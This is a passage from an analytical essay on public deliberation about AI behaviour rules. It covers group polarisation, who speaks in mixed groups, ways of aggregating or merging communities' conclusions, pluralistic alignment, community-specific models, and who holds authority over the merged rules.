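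Briefing material does less to counter social comparison, the other main explanation. People want the rest of the group to think well of them, so they move toward the view that seems dominant, or go a little further than the others in the direction the group admires.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) report an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative. A working-paper version by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie adds that the division between the cities grew and that opinions within the groups became more alike. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and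 Hastie (2010) report that even people's anonymous statements became more extreme and more uniform, so they were not just trying to impress each other.

For value elicitation, the loss of variety may matter more than the shift to more extreme views. If members of a community start with several views about a chatbot and finish with one, the organiser will record a consensus that the meeting helped to produce. But the Colorado researchers did not mix people from the two cities, so their results can't show what the same people would have concluded in mixed groups.

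### Whether rules and moderators prevent it

Sunstein (2000) accepts that groups in James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls, the method Meta later used for its Community Forums, do not systematically polarise. He attributes this to the setting, in which organisers present material with competing claims. But Deliberative Polls also mix people with different opinions, so either feature could be responsible.

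A Finnish experiment in 2012 compared discussion in like-minded and mixed groups. Researchers surveyed a random sample of adults around Turku and scored their answers to 14 questions about immigration, from 0 for the most opposed to 14 for the most favourable. They left out people near the middle and randomly assigned the others to like-minded groups, to mixed groups with four people from each side, or to a control group that only completed surveys. The 207 people who came to the discussions heard the same factual briefing. Trained moderators then led each group for a little over three hours, with rules for giving reasons and respecting other opinions. The table shows how average scores changed.

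| View before discussion | Mixed groups | Like-minded groups | No discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against immigration | +1.8 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| For immigration | No significant change | Slight increase | −0.5 |

Opponents of immigration became more favourable to it even when they talked only to each other, which is the reverse of what Sunstein's account predicts. But opponents in the control group, who had no discussion, moved almost as far, perhaps because people with extreme scores on one survey tend to score closer to the average on the next. Supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more favourable, while supporters who had no discussion became less favourable. Moderated discussion therefore did not make the opponents more extreme, but it may well have made the supporters more extreme.

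Mixing had a larger effect, at least at first. By the end of the day, 14 of the 44 opponents in mixed groups had changed sides, compared with 6 of the 42 in like-minded groups. Three weeks later the figures were 13 and 11. People learned about as much in both kinds of group. Overall, the share of correct answers to questions about immigration rose from 43% to 63%.

Participants also chose what to discuss, since each proposed a theme at the start. The two sides proposed much the same themes, except that none of the opponents suggested prejudice or racism. Leaving some people out of a group can therefore narrow its discussion, as including others can. A group of only opponents would have started without that subject, while any of the four supporters in a mixed group could have added it.

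Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, tested the rules themselves. They put 187 Finnish speakers into like-minded groups to discuss the status of Swedish, a minority language in Finland, for two hours. Half of the groups had a moderator and rules for discussion. In the other half, the moderator watched without intervening. On a scale from 0 to 14, people in the free discussions moved 0.31 points further in the direction they already leaned, while those with a moderator and rules moved 0.16 points back. All of them had received the same neutral information, so facts alone were not enough to prevent polarisation. (Fishkin's participants also receive competing arguments, which may do more.)

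The difference of about half a point is small. Lindell and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. They also treated individuals as independent, although people in the same group influence each other. They tested the moderator and the rules together, so nobody can tell which mattered. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) reaches the same conclusion, but it seems to draw on the same discussions and so adds little independent support.

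These results support giving any separate group a moderator and explicit rules. But they come from groups of strangers, and the participants in the immigration experiment did not know that the researchers had sorted them by opinion. People who come together because they share an identity know what they have in common, and Sunstein expects solidarity to strengthen polarisation.

### Who speaks in a mixed group

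Mixed groups have their own problem, since some members talk more and have more influence than others. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, studied how this depends on the number of women in a group and the group's decision rule. They randomly assigned people to groups of five with between zero and five women, and randomly assigned each group to decide by majority or unanimously. Each group had to agree on the most just way to redistribute money its members would earn from a task, without knowing what the task was. The decision affected how much people took home.

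Under majority rule, outnumbered women spoke less than the men in their groups, and other members rated them as less influential. The gap disappeared when women were in a large majority. It also disappeared when women were few but the group had to be unanimous, because nobody could ignore a person whose consent they needed. But unanimity also strengthens outnumbered men, so women in the majority gain less from their numbers than they would under majority rule.

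In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that women lost influence partly through interruptions. When women were outnumbered and the group decided by majority rule, they received more negative than positive interruptions as they spoke, and then lost influence in other people's eyes and their own. Interruptions were more often positive when the group had many women or had to decide unanimously.

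The group's composition also changed what people talked about. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert, in *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, analysed the speech of 470 people in 94 groups. They counted references to children, families, the poor and the needy, which earlier surveys had found women prioritised more than men did. Under majority rule, women raised these subjects more often when they were in the majority, men's references shifted in a similar way, and the groups' decisions were more generous to the poor. This is better evidence for Fraser's argument than a count of interruptions, because it connects unequal status to the content of a discussion and its result.

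Before deciding to hold separate meetings, an organiser who is worried about a small community can put several of its members in each mixed group it joins, even if that leaves other groups without any. The organiser can also require everyone's consent to the final text. But Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that requiring unanimity may put pressure on a minority to give way at the end, so hearing more from its members does not guarantee that they get what they want.

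It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to other kinds of inequality. The researchers recruited only non-Hispanic white participants because they expected race to have strong effects of its own. Their results therefore provide little direct evidence of how an African American participant would fare in a mostly white group.

### What people with less power gain by meeting separately

In a 2009 case study, Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond examined separate discussion among people from marginalised groups. They followed the group through a consensus conference, in which members of the public question experts and write joint recommendations. Participants came away with more knowledge of the subject, more confidence in their ability to take part in politics and more trust in other people. Their opinions did not polarise.

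Supporters of deliberation usually expect these benefits from mixed groups, so the case shows that people can also get them when they meet separately. It can't show that separation caused them, because there was no mixed conference to compare. The same people might have gained as much in a mixed conference with a good moderator.

Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund suggest in *Talking with like-minded people* that people who are less well equipped to face political disagreement may find it easier to take part in a protected space with others who share their views. If so, separate groups might also let an organiser hear from people who would have stayed silent in a mixed group or not come at all.

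How participants felt about a discussion is a poor guide to how the mix of people affected their views. In three Finnish experiments on nuclear power, immigration and the Swedish language, people mostly felt that others had heard and respected them, whether or not their group disagreed. Disagreement slightly reduced satisfaction only in the experiment on nuclear power. This tolerance of disagreement counts in favour of mixing. But because satisfaction depended so little on whether a group disagreed, the high satisfaction that many of the AI projects report reveals little about whether a different mix of people would have said something else.

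### How discussion can make preferences easier to combine

Discussion in a mixed group might help with aggregation even if it changes nobody's mind about which option is best. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting cannot produce a cycle like Condorcet's if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed in one order such that every voter has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it on either side.

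Suppose three people are deciding what a chatbot should do when a user asks for its opinion on a moral controversy. It could refuse (R), set out both sides (B) or give a view of its own (V). Their rankings are:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | R, B, V | R, B, V |
| **Ben** | B, V, R | B, V, R |
| **Chloe** | V, R, B | V, B, R |

Before the discussion, R beats B by two votes to one, B beats V and V beats R, so no option wins. The natural way to order the options is by how far the chatbot commits itself, which gives R, B, V. Ana's and Ben's rankings fit this order, but Chloe's does not, because she puts B, the middle option, last. If the discussion leads her to think in terms of commitment as well, she will rank B second. B then beats both R and V by two votes to one, so majority voting produces a winner even though the three still have different favourites.

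Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested this idea with data from Deliberative Polls. For each set of options, they looked for the order that fitted the largest share of participants' rankings. In the example, that share rises from two of the three people to all three. In the polls, it generally rose after deliberation, and it rose more on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement about which option was best did not account for the change.

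Participants in those polls met in mixed groups, with briefing material and experts. The polls had no like-minded groups for comparison, so the results show the effect of the whole procedure, and mixing may account for only part of that effect.

A shared order also brings a shared framing, which can hide people's original concerns, and this matters for the choice between one public and several. Chloe may originally have ranked B last out of concern for candour rather than commitment, because she thinks a chatbot should either speak honestly or stay silent, and dislikes a show of balance that conceals a view. She made the vote work by adopting the others' way of looking at the question, but someone who sees only the final rankings would not learn that candour was an issue. If Chloe belongs to a community whose members share her concern, a separate discussion could have developed it before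 she met Ana and Ben.

### How far the results apply to rules for AI

People usually come to a discussion of immigration or redistribution with opinions, but many have none about how a chatbot should behave, as the "don't know" answers in Meta's forum showed. Group polarisation strengthens leanings people already have, so it may be weaker when they have no opinion to begin with. The first arguments they hear could have more influence instead, which would make the choice of briefing material and examples more important than it is in politics. List and colleagues' finding about less prominent issues is consistent with this, since people seem readier to adopt a common view of a question they have not thought much about.

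A community defined by a shared identity also differs from Sunstein's enclaves, whose members share opinions. The Finnish and Colorado researchers separated people by political outlook, whereas STELA separated them by gender and ethnicity. Disabled people discussing AI may disagree about privacy as much as a random group would, in which case they have no shared leaning for discussion to strengthen. They are more likely to lean the same way on whether a chatbot should describe disability as a tragedy. The risk of polarisation from separate discussion is therefore greatest on the questions that most concern the community as a group, and those questions are usually the reason for separating it.

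Whether a shift of this kind is a fault depends on what caused it. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, used a Finnish experiment on immigration to challenge the usual view that moderation is a good result of deliberation and polarisation a suspicious one. They found that people who became more extreme did not differ in social background, thinking or feelings from those who became more moderate. In Fraser's examples, women who compared their experiences at work became more convinced that harassment was a serious problem, and they were right to. From outside, this would look like group polarisation. To distinguish learning from conformity, an organiser needs to record the reasons people gave as well as their average position before and after a meeting.

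The results on speaking time probably apply to AI more directly, because they depend on status and numbers as well as on the subject. Karpowitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which people credited men with more competence on subjects they considered masculine. Technology may well be one, and people who work with computers can also claim expertise. Text-based systems remove interruptions, but in DeepMind's experiments with AI agents, influence was unequal even when every agent had one message per round.

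The effect of the decision rule is harder to transfer to discussions about AI. The groups that Karpowitz and colleagues studied had to make a decision that affected their own earnings. Many discussions about AI end without a group decision, and the organisers write the rules later. In that case nobody needs an outnumbered member's consent, so outnumbered members lack the protection that a unanimity rule gives them.

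### What a direct comparison would need

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to mixed or separate groups and given both the same question about AI behaviour. Recursive Public asked two different groups the same question, and Meta's forums used the same proposals in several countries, but neither included mixed groups for comparison.

A suitable experiment would recruit members of one community, such as people who use screen readers, along with people from outside it. It would randomly assign the members to separate groups, to mixed groups or to working alone. Moderators, briefing material, time and payment would be the same for everyone. The argument for separation is about framing, so an experiment in which every group had to answer the organiser's question could fail to detect the effect of separation. Half of the groups should therefore comment on a fixed set of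 chatbot responses, and the others should begin by deciding what problems to discuss.

The researchers would need people working alone as a comparison because a separate group contains more members of the community than a mixed group of the same size. Suppose 20% of the community's members already have a particular concern and would mention it in any group. A separate group of eight has an 83% chance ($1-0.8^8$) of including at least one of them. A mixed group with four members of the community has a 59% chance, if nobody from outside shares the concern. Separate groups would therefore raise it more often even if discussion contributed nothing. The researchers could combine the lists of eight people who worked alone and compare them with the list from a separate group of eight. Only concerns that appear more often after discussion would support Fraser's claim that people find new words for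 their needs by talking among themselves.

The study should include at least two kinds of mixed group, some with one member of the community and others with four, since outnumbered people may speak less. The researchers would record speaking time, private opinions before and after discussion, and how many of each person's points appear in the final rules. People who did not know which kind of group had written a list could judge whether it contained a new problem or restated a familiar one. Finally, developers could train or instruct a model with each set of rules and ask other members of the community to compare the responses without knowing which rules the model had followed.

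Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference in opinion, 0.4 standard deviations, at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about 98 people in each condition if their answers are independent. People in the same group influence each other, so the number has to be multiplied by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of community members in each group and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in opinion that lies between groups. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the separate condition needs 21 groups of eight. The mixed condition, with four members of the community in each group, needs 32 groups. That makes 296 members of a single community, before adding those who work alone or join groups as the only member, whereas STELA had 44 participants from four communities.

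## Combining the results of separate deliberations

Communities that meet separately may want different things, and a developer who offers one model to everyone still has to choose between them. In that case, separate deliberation only postpones aggregation. The developer eventually combines the conclusions of groups instead of the votes of individuals, and the two methods can give opposite results.

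### Counting groups and counting people

Suppose three communities each hold a meeting where three people vote on the same proposed rule. In each of the first two meetings, two people vote yes. In the third, nobody does. If each community has one vote, the rule passes by two to one. But only four of the nine people voted yes, so if each person has one vote, it fails by five to four.

The results differ because a group that reports only its verdict leaves out the size of its majority, so a 2–1 vote counts as much as a 3–0 vote. The gap can be much wider in larger cases. With 101 groups of 101 people, a rule can pass with the support of 51 people in each of 51 groups, which is 2,601 of 10,201 people, or about 25%.

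The groups could report their counts instead of their verdicts. But if they differ in size, organisers still have to decide how to weight the counts. If $y_g$ of the $n_g$ people in group $g$ vote yes, and there are $k$ groups, overall support is

$$\frac{\sum_g y_g}{\sum_g n_g}\quad\text{with equal weight for persons, or}\quad\frac{1}{k}\sum_g\frac{y_g}{n_g}\quad\text{with equal weight for groups.}$$

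A rule might have 40% support in a community of 900 people and 80% support in each of two communities of 50. Overall support is 44% (440 of 1,000) if every person counts equally, but 67% if every community does. Counting communities equally gives each member of a small community 18 times as much influence as a member of the large one.

Giving groups equal weight is hard to defend if the rule affects everyone in the same way. Yet if each person counts equally, the large community can settle almost any disputed question by itself, and the small communities' meetings will rarely change the outcome. Equal weight for groups makes more sense for a rule that mainly affects the small communities, such as one about how a chatbot describes them. The right weights can't be inferred from the number of participants. STELA's groups were similar in size because of how the researchers recruited them, although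 the four communities differ in size.

Whoever draws the groups has as much power as whoever sets the weights. In the example with nine people, regrouping can defeat the rule without anyone changing their mind. If a supporter from the first group swaps places with an opponent from the last, the groups have one, two and one votes in favour, and the rule fails by two groups to one. If everyone stays in place but the three opponents in the last group are treated as three separate communities, much as an organiser could divide Southeast Asians into Filipinos, Vietnamese and Thais, the rule fails by three groups to two.

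A method that requires some support in every group, such as Polis's consensus score or max-min reward, would also reject the rule, since the last group unanimously opposes it. But none of these calculations shows why the group opposes it. The rule may harm the group's members, or they may have misunderstood it, and the two cases call for different responses.

### Merging the results into one set of rules

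If delegates from each community negotiate the final text together, the last group's delegate could explain the objection, and the others might find wording that avoids the harm. Delegates can also trade away something their community cares about, and they then have to justify the trade to members who did not take part. The leaders of the ISAIAH coalition could do this after years of practice, but few value elicitation projects last long enough for delegates to get that much practice.

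Researchers can merge the results more quickly themselves, as in STELA. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, criticise both STELA and Collective Constitutional AI for reducing what participants said to a single set of general principles, which leaves little room for conflicting views to coexist. They also object that such principles ignore what a system is for. One of STELA's rules is that a chatbot "should not pretend to know the user personally". This is sensible for a chatbot that gives advice, but not for a video game character who is supposed to be the player's old friend. A merged rule can therefore omit the setting in which people wanted it to apply.

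The legal scholar Gilad Abiri also defends a single text. In a thought experiment in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), he proposes that the public in each jurisdiction draft a constitution through hearings, citizen assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use that constitution to train every frontier model operating there. Abiri argues that a private company's principles lack legitimacy partly because they do not come from any particular political community. If so, citizens gain something by working out one text together that they would not gain by writing several apart. But people who lose the argument would have fewer alternatives. Someone who dislikes one company's rules today can try another company's model, whereas under Abiri's proposal every frontier model in the jurisdiction would follow the same constitution.

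### Writing disagreement into the constitution

A single text can show where communities disagree. In *Living constitutions* (2026), Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark propose marking each provision of a constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. Their proposal is meant for open-source models that a country develops for itself, and they use Denmark as their example.

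A provision is settled when deliberation produces a text that nobody has a material objection to. Commitments grounded in human rights count as settled from the start, and so do hard limits on what the system may do. A provision is contested when people still disagree in good faith after deliberating. The constitution then contains a main version and at least one minority version, with a note of who proposed each and why. All versions have the same standing. A provision is underdetermined when the drafters intentionally leave a matter open until someone interprets the constitution or deploys the model, for instance because the model will operate in countries with conflicting laws.

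Anyone taking part may propose that a provision is contested, but has to show that the disagreement meets three criteria:

- It persists after informed deliberation.
- It belongs to a constituency, not just to individuals.
- It concerns values, not facts that evidence could settle.

A deliberative body decides whether to grant the status and reviews it at regular intervals. If the disagreement has ended, the provision becomes settled again. The body can also make a minority version the main one. It drafts every version itself, because Beltoft and colleagues expect minority versions would be worse if someone else wrote them.

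The researchers compare the minority versions to dissenting opinions in constitutional courts, which later majorities sometimes adopt. The record would also show whether the same community is repeatedly in the minority. Under the Danish proposal, Collective Constitutional AI could have kept both of its opposing statements about individual liberty and the common good, but only if participants had discussed them first and had still been divided by social position.

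That last condition excludes some serious disagreements, because a view scattered across every community would not qualify, however many people held it. The view of the Remesh participants who rejected all restrictions on what an AI assistant may answer could be an example. The majority on the deliberative body also decides whether a minority's disagreement counts.

The proposal by Beltoft and colleagues leaves it to the people who train and deploy a model to decide how it should handle a contested provision. They might have the model set out the different positions, use a minority version in the settings where it applies, or refer the question to a human. They might also have it follow the main version every time, in which case the minority version would appear in the document without influencing the model.

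The researchers simulated the process to see whether people acting in bad faith could ruin it. In each of 100 rounds, 20 of 1,000 simulated citizens proposed a provision. A committee of 50 voted on the proposals. Half its members were developers, all of them honest, and half were randomly chosen citizens. In one attack, malicious citizens proposed harmful provisions. In another, they flooded the committee with false claims that provisions were contested. A run passed if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. The table shows the largest share of malicious citizens at which at least 95% of runs passed.

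| Attack | Share of malicious citizens |
|---|---|
| Harmful proposals | 55% |
| Half the attackers use each method | 65% |
| False claims of disagreement | 80% |

These thresholds depend heavily on the honest developers. In the simulation, an honest committee member votes for a harmful proposal 15% of the time, and a malicious one 95% of the time. If half the citizens are malicious, a harmful proposal gets about 17.5 votes on average, well short of the 25 it needs. If all of them are, it gets 25 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.15 = 27.5, just enough to pass. With a mix of attacks and at least three-quarters of citizens malicious, the median share of harmless provisions was 100% when developers held three-quarters of the seats, 58% when they held half, and zero when they held a quarter. So the process can withstand many malicious citizens if enough seats are already filled with trustworthy people. The simulation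 can't show that developers are trustworthy, and a company may have a commercial interest in a particular provision.

It also reveals little about how the process would treat minorities, because the simulated citizens do not belong to communities. Each provision is either harmful or harmless, and the simulation assumes that an honest committee member can tell whether a disagreement is genuine 90% of the time. A real minority would want to know that rate. The 80% threshold for false claims is also too reassuring, because the test counts only harmful provisions, while false claims do their damage by crowding out genuine ones. On average across all shares of malicious citizens, the committee granted 46% of genuine claims when attackers made false claims, compared with 83% when they proposed harmful provisions.

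Even with no malicious citizens, the committee granted only 82% of genuine claims and finished with an average of 465 items waiting. The 20 new proposals alone used up its capacity of 20 items per round. A real committee could easily have the same problem, because it needs time to hear the disagreements it records.

### One model with several answers

Beltoft and colleagues take their suggestions for contested provisions from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues. The paper distinguishes three ways a single model can reflect several views. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers. (The "Overton window" is the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerable model can adopt a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in some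 population would give it.

Suppose the nine people in the earlier example voted on whether it is acceptable to read a teenager's messages, and parents now ask a chatbot the same question. A chatbot following Overton pluralism would explain the case for each side. A steerable one could say yes to a parent from the first community and no to a parent from the last. A distributional one would say yes to four parents in nine and no to the others.

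Setting out both sides preserves the most of the separate deliberations, since parents can learn the reasons as well as the conclusions. Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, though generative social choice could help by supplying statements in proportion to their support. Setting out both sides also stops working when the model has to act, since an AI agent with access to the teenager's phone will either forward the messages to the parent or not.

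Steering preserves each community's own conclusion, but it requires some way to determine which perspective the model should adopt. This may work well if parents choose for themselves. If software guesses from their name or location, it makes the kind of assumption about users that STELA's participants objected to.

Matching the population is useful for predicting survey answers, but it is a strange way to give advice, because two parents in the same situation could get opposite answers by chance. The developers would also still have to choose weights, which for the communities of 900, 50 and 50 would determine whether the model should say yes 44% or 67% of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes matching harder too, because it narrows a model's outputs towards the preferences of the people who supplied the feedback, according to research cited by Peter and Devlin.

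### Separate models for communities

Each community can instead have its own model. The Community Models software checks each question against the community's constitution, drafts an answer, compares the draft with the principles, and revises it before the user sees it. CIP describes three of the groups that tried this. One group, of Sri Lankan journalists, wanted a model that could explain AI policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, using local examples. Another, of Nigerian digital influencers, wanted the model to warn about ethical limits and to suggest solutions from their own communities before outside help.

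The third group, the Second Life Project, supports people returning to society after long prison sentences. Therapists employed by parole departments can pass on what clients tell them to parole agents, so ordinary advice to talk to a therapist may put someone at risk. The group's constitution therefore requires the model to recommend contacting a lawyer before a parole officer. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this need. This is a good example of what a separate process can contribute, although a single former prisoner in a mixed group could also have raised the issue.

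All three groups finished their constitutions and got working models, but made little use of the models. CIP gives no usage figures. Its explanation, based on observation and conversations with the groups, is that people mostly use chatbots alone and can get what they want from a leading model by describing it in the prompt. Participants also found it easier to agree on values such as fairness than to say where existing models failed them.

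CIP concludes that community constitutions are more useful for systems that individuals can't control, such as AI tutors in a school district, triage in a hospital or legal tools in a state court. This seems right, but it brings back the problem of combining what different communities want, which separate models were supposed to avoid. A school district contains many communities, and their pupils may all have to use the same tutor unless the district can offer several versions.

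Peter and Devlin argue that when a few companies decide what counts as helpful or harmful, they control which kinds of knowledge their models spread, and this reinforces the power they already have. This argument for decentralising does not depend on how much people use such models. Recruiting more diverse participants does not solve the problem if the company keeps the final decision. Peter and Devlin want specific communities to make that decision for specific uses. Developers would have to say whom a model serves and for what purpose, allow conflicting values to coexist, and give participants influence over the finished system. Peter and Devlin class Collective Constitutional AI, STELA and PRISM as mere consultation by the last of these standards.

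Community Models gave participants more influence than those projects did, because each group's principles applied directly to its own chatbot. But a constitution applied when the chatbot answers can't supply knowledge the underlying model lacks. A company that owns the model can also change or withdraw it. Models that anyone can download and modify reduce this dependence, though the community then needs money and technical skill to run one. Peter and Devlin acknowledge that changing alignment cannot by itself correct wider inequalities.

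In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Audrey Tang, now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, also calls for community-scale assistants, which developers would tune to a community's history, dialect and norms. Tang also wants laws that let users take their data with them when they change services. Such laws would make it easier to switch from a large company's chatbot, but CIP's experience suggests that many people would have no reason to leave.

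### Local decisions within shared limits

Different decisions can be made at different levels. In *AI governance through fractal scaling*, Eglash, Nayebare and colleagues (2024) argue that human rights should apply globally, and that an AI system asked whether education harms women, for example, should answer no wherever the user lives. But they want local control over AI's economic effects, so that neither large companies nor authoritarian states dictate them. They model this on the way trees branch, with a similar pattern at every scale from trunk to twig.

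Ubuntu-AI, from the same team, is an attempt to start one such branch. Artists upload pictures of their work, and any AI company that wants the collected data must pay into a fund. Dividing $40,000 among 40,000 contributors would give each a dollar, so the team decided instead to hold a lottery, awarding $1,000 a week for 40 weeks from its OpenAI grant. The code is open, so another community can copy the platform and change the rules without anyone's agreement. Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues (2023) mention a request for an African American version in *Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI*. At the time of the report, contributors could only comment on each other's work, but the team planned to add forums and deliberation software, and eventually to hand over ownership and governance.

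Local decisions could also be made in cities. Mushkani (2026), in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, draws on work with community organisations in Montréal to propose rules for AI systems that score streets or generate images of planned changes. Standing groups of residents, called deliberative cells, would keep a register of which criteria people agree on well enough to measure and which are contested. The city could combine everyone's ratings into one score for the agreed criteria, but would have to report results separately for the contested ones. The cells could recommend pausing or revising a system, and residents could trigger a review by complaining.

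A single score for safety can mislead. Image generators sometimes add police officers when asked for a safe street, but not everyone associates the police with safety. Combining answers can also hide neutral ones. In a test of a model trained on residents' preferences, participants made 2,100 comparisons between its images and the original model's. They preferred the trained model's image 700 times and the original model's 300 times, and had no preference 1,100 times. The trained model won 70% of the definite choices but only a third of all comparisons. Mushkani sees so many neutral answers as a reason to review the question, but acknowledges that some may come from tiredness.

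Reporting results separately also has risks. Another part of the project predicts how six self-identified groups would rate a street, and Mushkani warns that these broad categories can hide differences within each group. Only 12 people rated the images used for training, so each group's scores also come from very few people. The deliberative cells are still a proposal, and Mushkani leaves open whether they would remain representative over time and whether cities would use the power to pause a system.

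### Isolation, internal dissent and harm to outsiders

A community's own model could isolate its users. Daily users might keep hearing the community's views from a source that sounds authoritative, and Sunstein's work on like-minded groups gives some reason to worry about this. It is unclear how far his findings apply to chatbots, which don't give users the approval of their neighbours. The risk also depends heavily on the model's constitution, since a principle that the model should dismiss outsiders' arguments would isolate users, but advice to call a lawyer first would not.

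The AI Frontiers essay describes a possible safeguard in which training rewards answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. But if the opposing views come from outside the community, this training could remove the differences the community wanted. A more limited safeguard would let communities choose tone, examples and priorities, but require every model to give the same answers on matters of fact and be able to explain the other side's position when asked.

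Separate models can also give a community's majority power over its own members. CIP uses Polis's consensus score within each community, but the score protects only the opinion groups that the software finds. A gay teenager in a conservative religious community may be alone in his views, or too frightened to vote for them.

Being able to leave would help him more than a better formula. An adult who dislikes the community's chatbot can open a different one in seconds. A pupil can't do this if the school chooses the tutor, nor can a patient if the hospital chooses the triage system. These are the settings CIP recommends for community constitutions. People in that position need protections that no local vote can remove, such as accurate information about health and abuse, and somewhere outside the community to complain.

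Some choices affect people who had no part in making them. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) agree that most decisions about using AI are best left to individuals. They see a stronger case for deciding collectively when a choice affects third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are serious enough to justify a democratic process. Their examples include the safety standards a powerful new model must meet before its release. If one community's model helps people write convincing scams, the victims may live anywhere, so other communities can't protect their members just by forbidding this in their own models.

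Tang's essay describes such a case from Taiwan, where scammers in 2024 were using AI-generated videos of well-known people to advertise fake investments. The government texted 200,000 people at random to ask what to do, and 447 people who together matched the make-up of the population deliberated in groups of ten. Parliament then unanimously supported new laws, and in Tang's account the advertisements were gone by 2025. Tang was a minister and is not a neutral witness, but the example shows that people can deliberate in separate groups and still produce a single rule for everyone.

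People also disagree about what counts as harm to outsiders. An opponent of abortion may believe that a model harms a third party by helping someone arrange one, while a supporter thinks the decision concerns only the person making it. Any plan for local rules within shared limits therefore needs someone with the authority to set the limits.

### Who has authority over the merger

Ovadya and colleagues rank decisions from L0 to L5 by how much power an organisation has transferred to a democratic process. The right-hand column below applies these levels to a company that combines the results of separate deliberations.

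| Level | Power of the democratic process | Application to a merger |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Staff write the rules |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Staff use the communities' results as they see fit |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision, which the company can change or veto only in ways fixed beforehand | The company fixes the method of merging and the grounds for a veto before the communities meet |
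| L3 | Makes binding decisions | The company must adopt the merged rules if they are feasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions | Communities meet whenever a new model is due, and the result is binding |
| L5 | Also decides how and when such processes take place | Communities help decide who counts as a group and how much weight each has |

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums at L1. They say Collective Constitutional AI could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how to remove duplicates, rewrite statements and choose which to accept. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues mention this as a sign that the process informed development, while Peter and Devlin cite it to show how little influence consultation gives people.

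A higher level is not always better. If participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process commits the company to a bad decision. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on individual social media posts, is at L4, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

When deliberations are separate, the level depends on how their results are combined. A company could let every community write its rules without interference and still be at L1 if the company's staff combine those rules however they like. In the example with nine people, anyone who sees the votes before choosing whether to count groups or people can choose the outcome. A company gives up this power if it announces the groups, the weights and the voting rule before the first meeting, which takes little effort.

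Someone still has to choose the groups and weights. Beltoft and colleagues call this a bootstrapping problem, since nobody can have democratic authority to design the first democratic process. They propose a joint committee of developers and citizens. The committee was safest in their simulation when developers held three-quarters of the seats, but they admit that this split would reduce the citizens' power. A later assembly could correct the founders' choices by admitting excluded communities and redrawing the groups, but only if the founders had given it that power.
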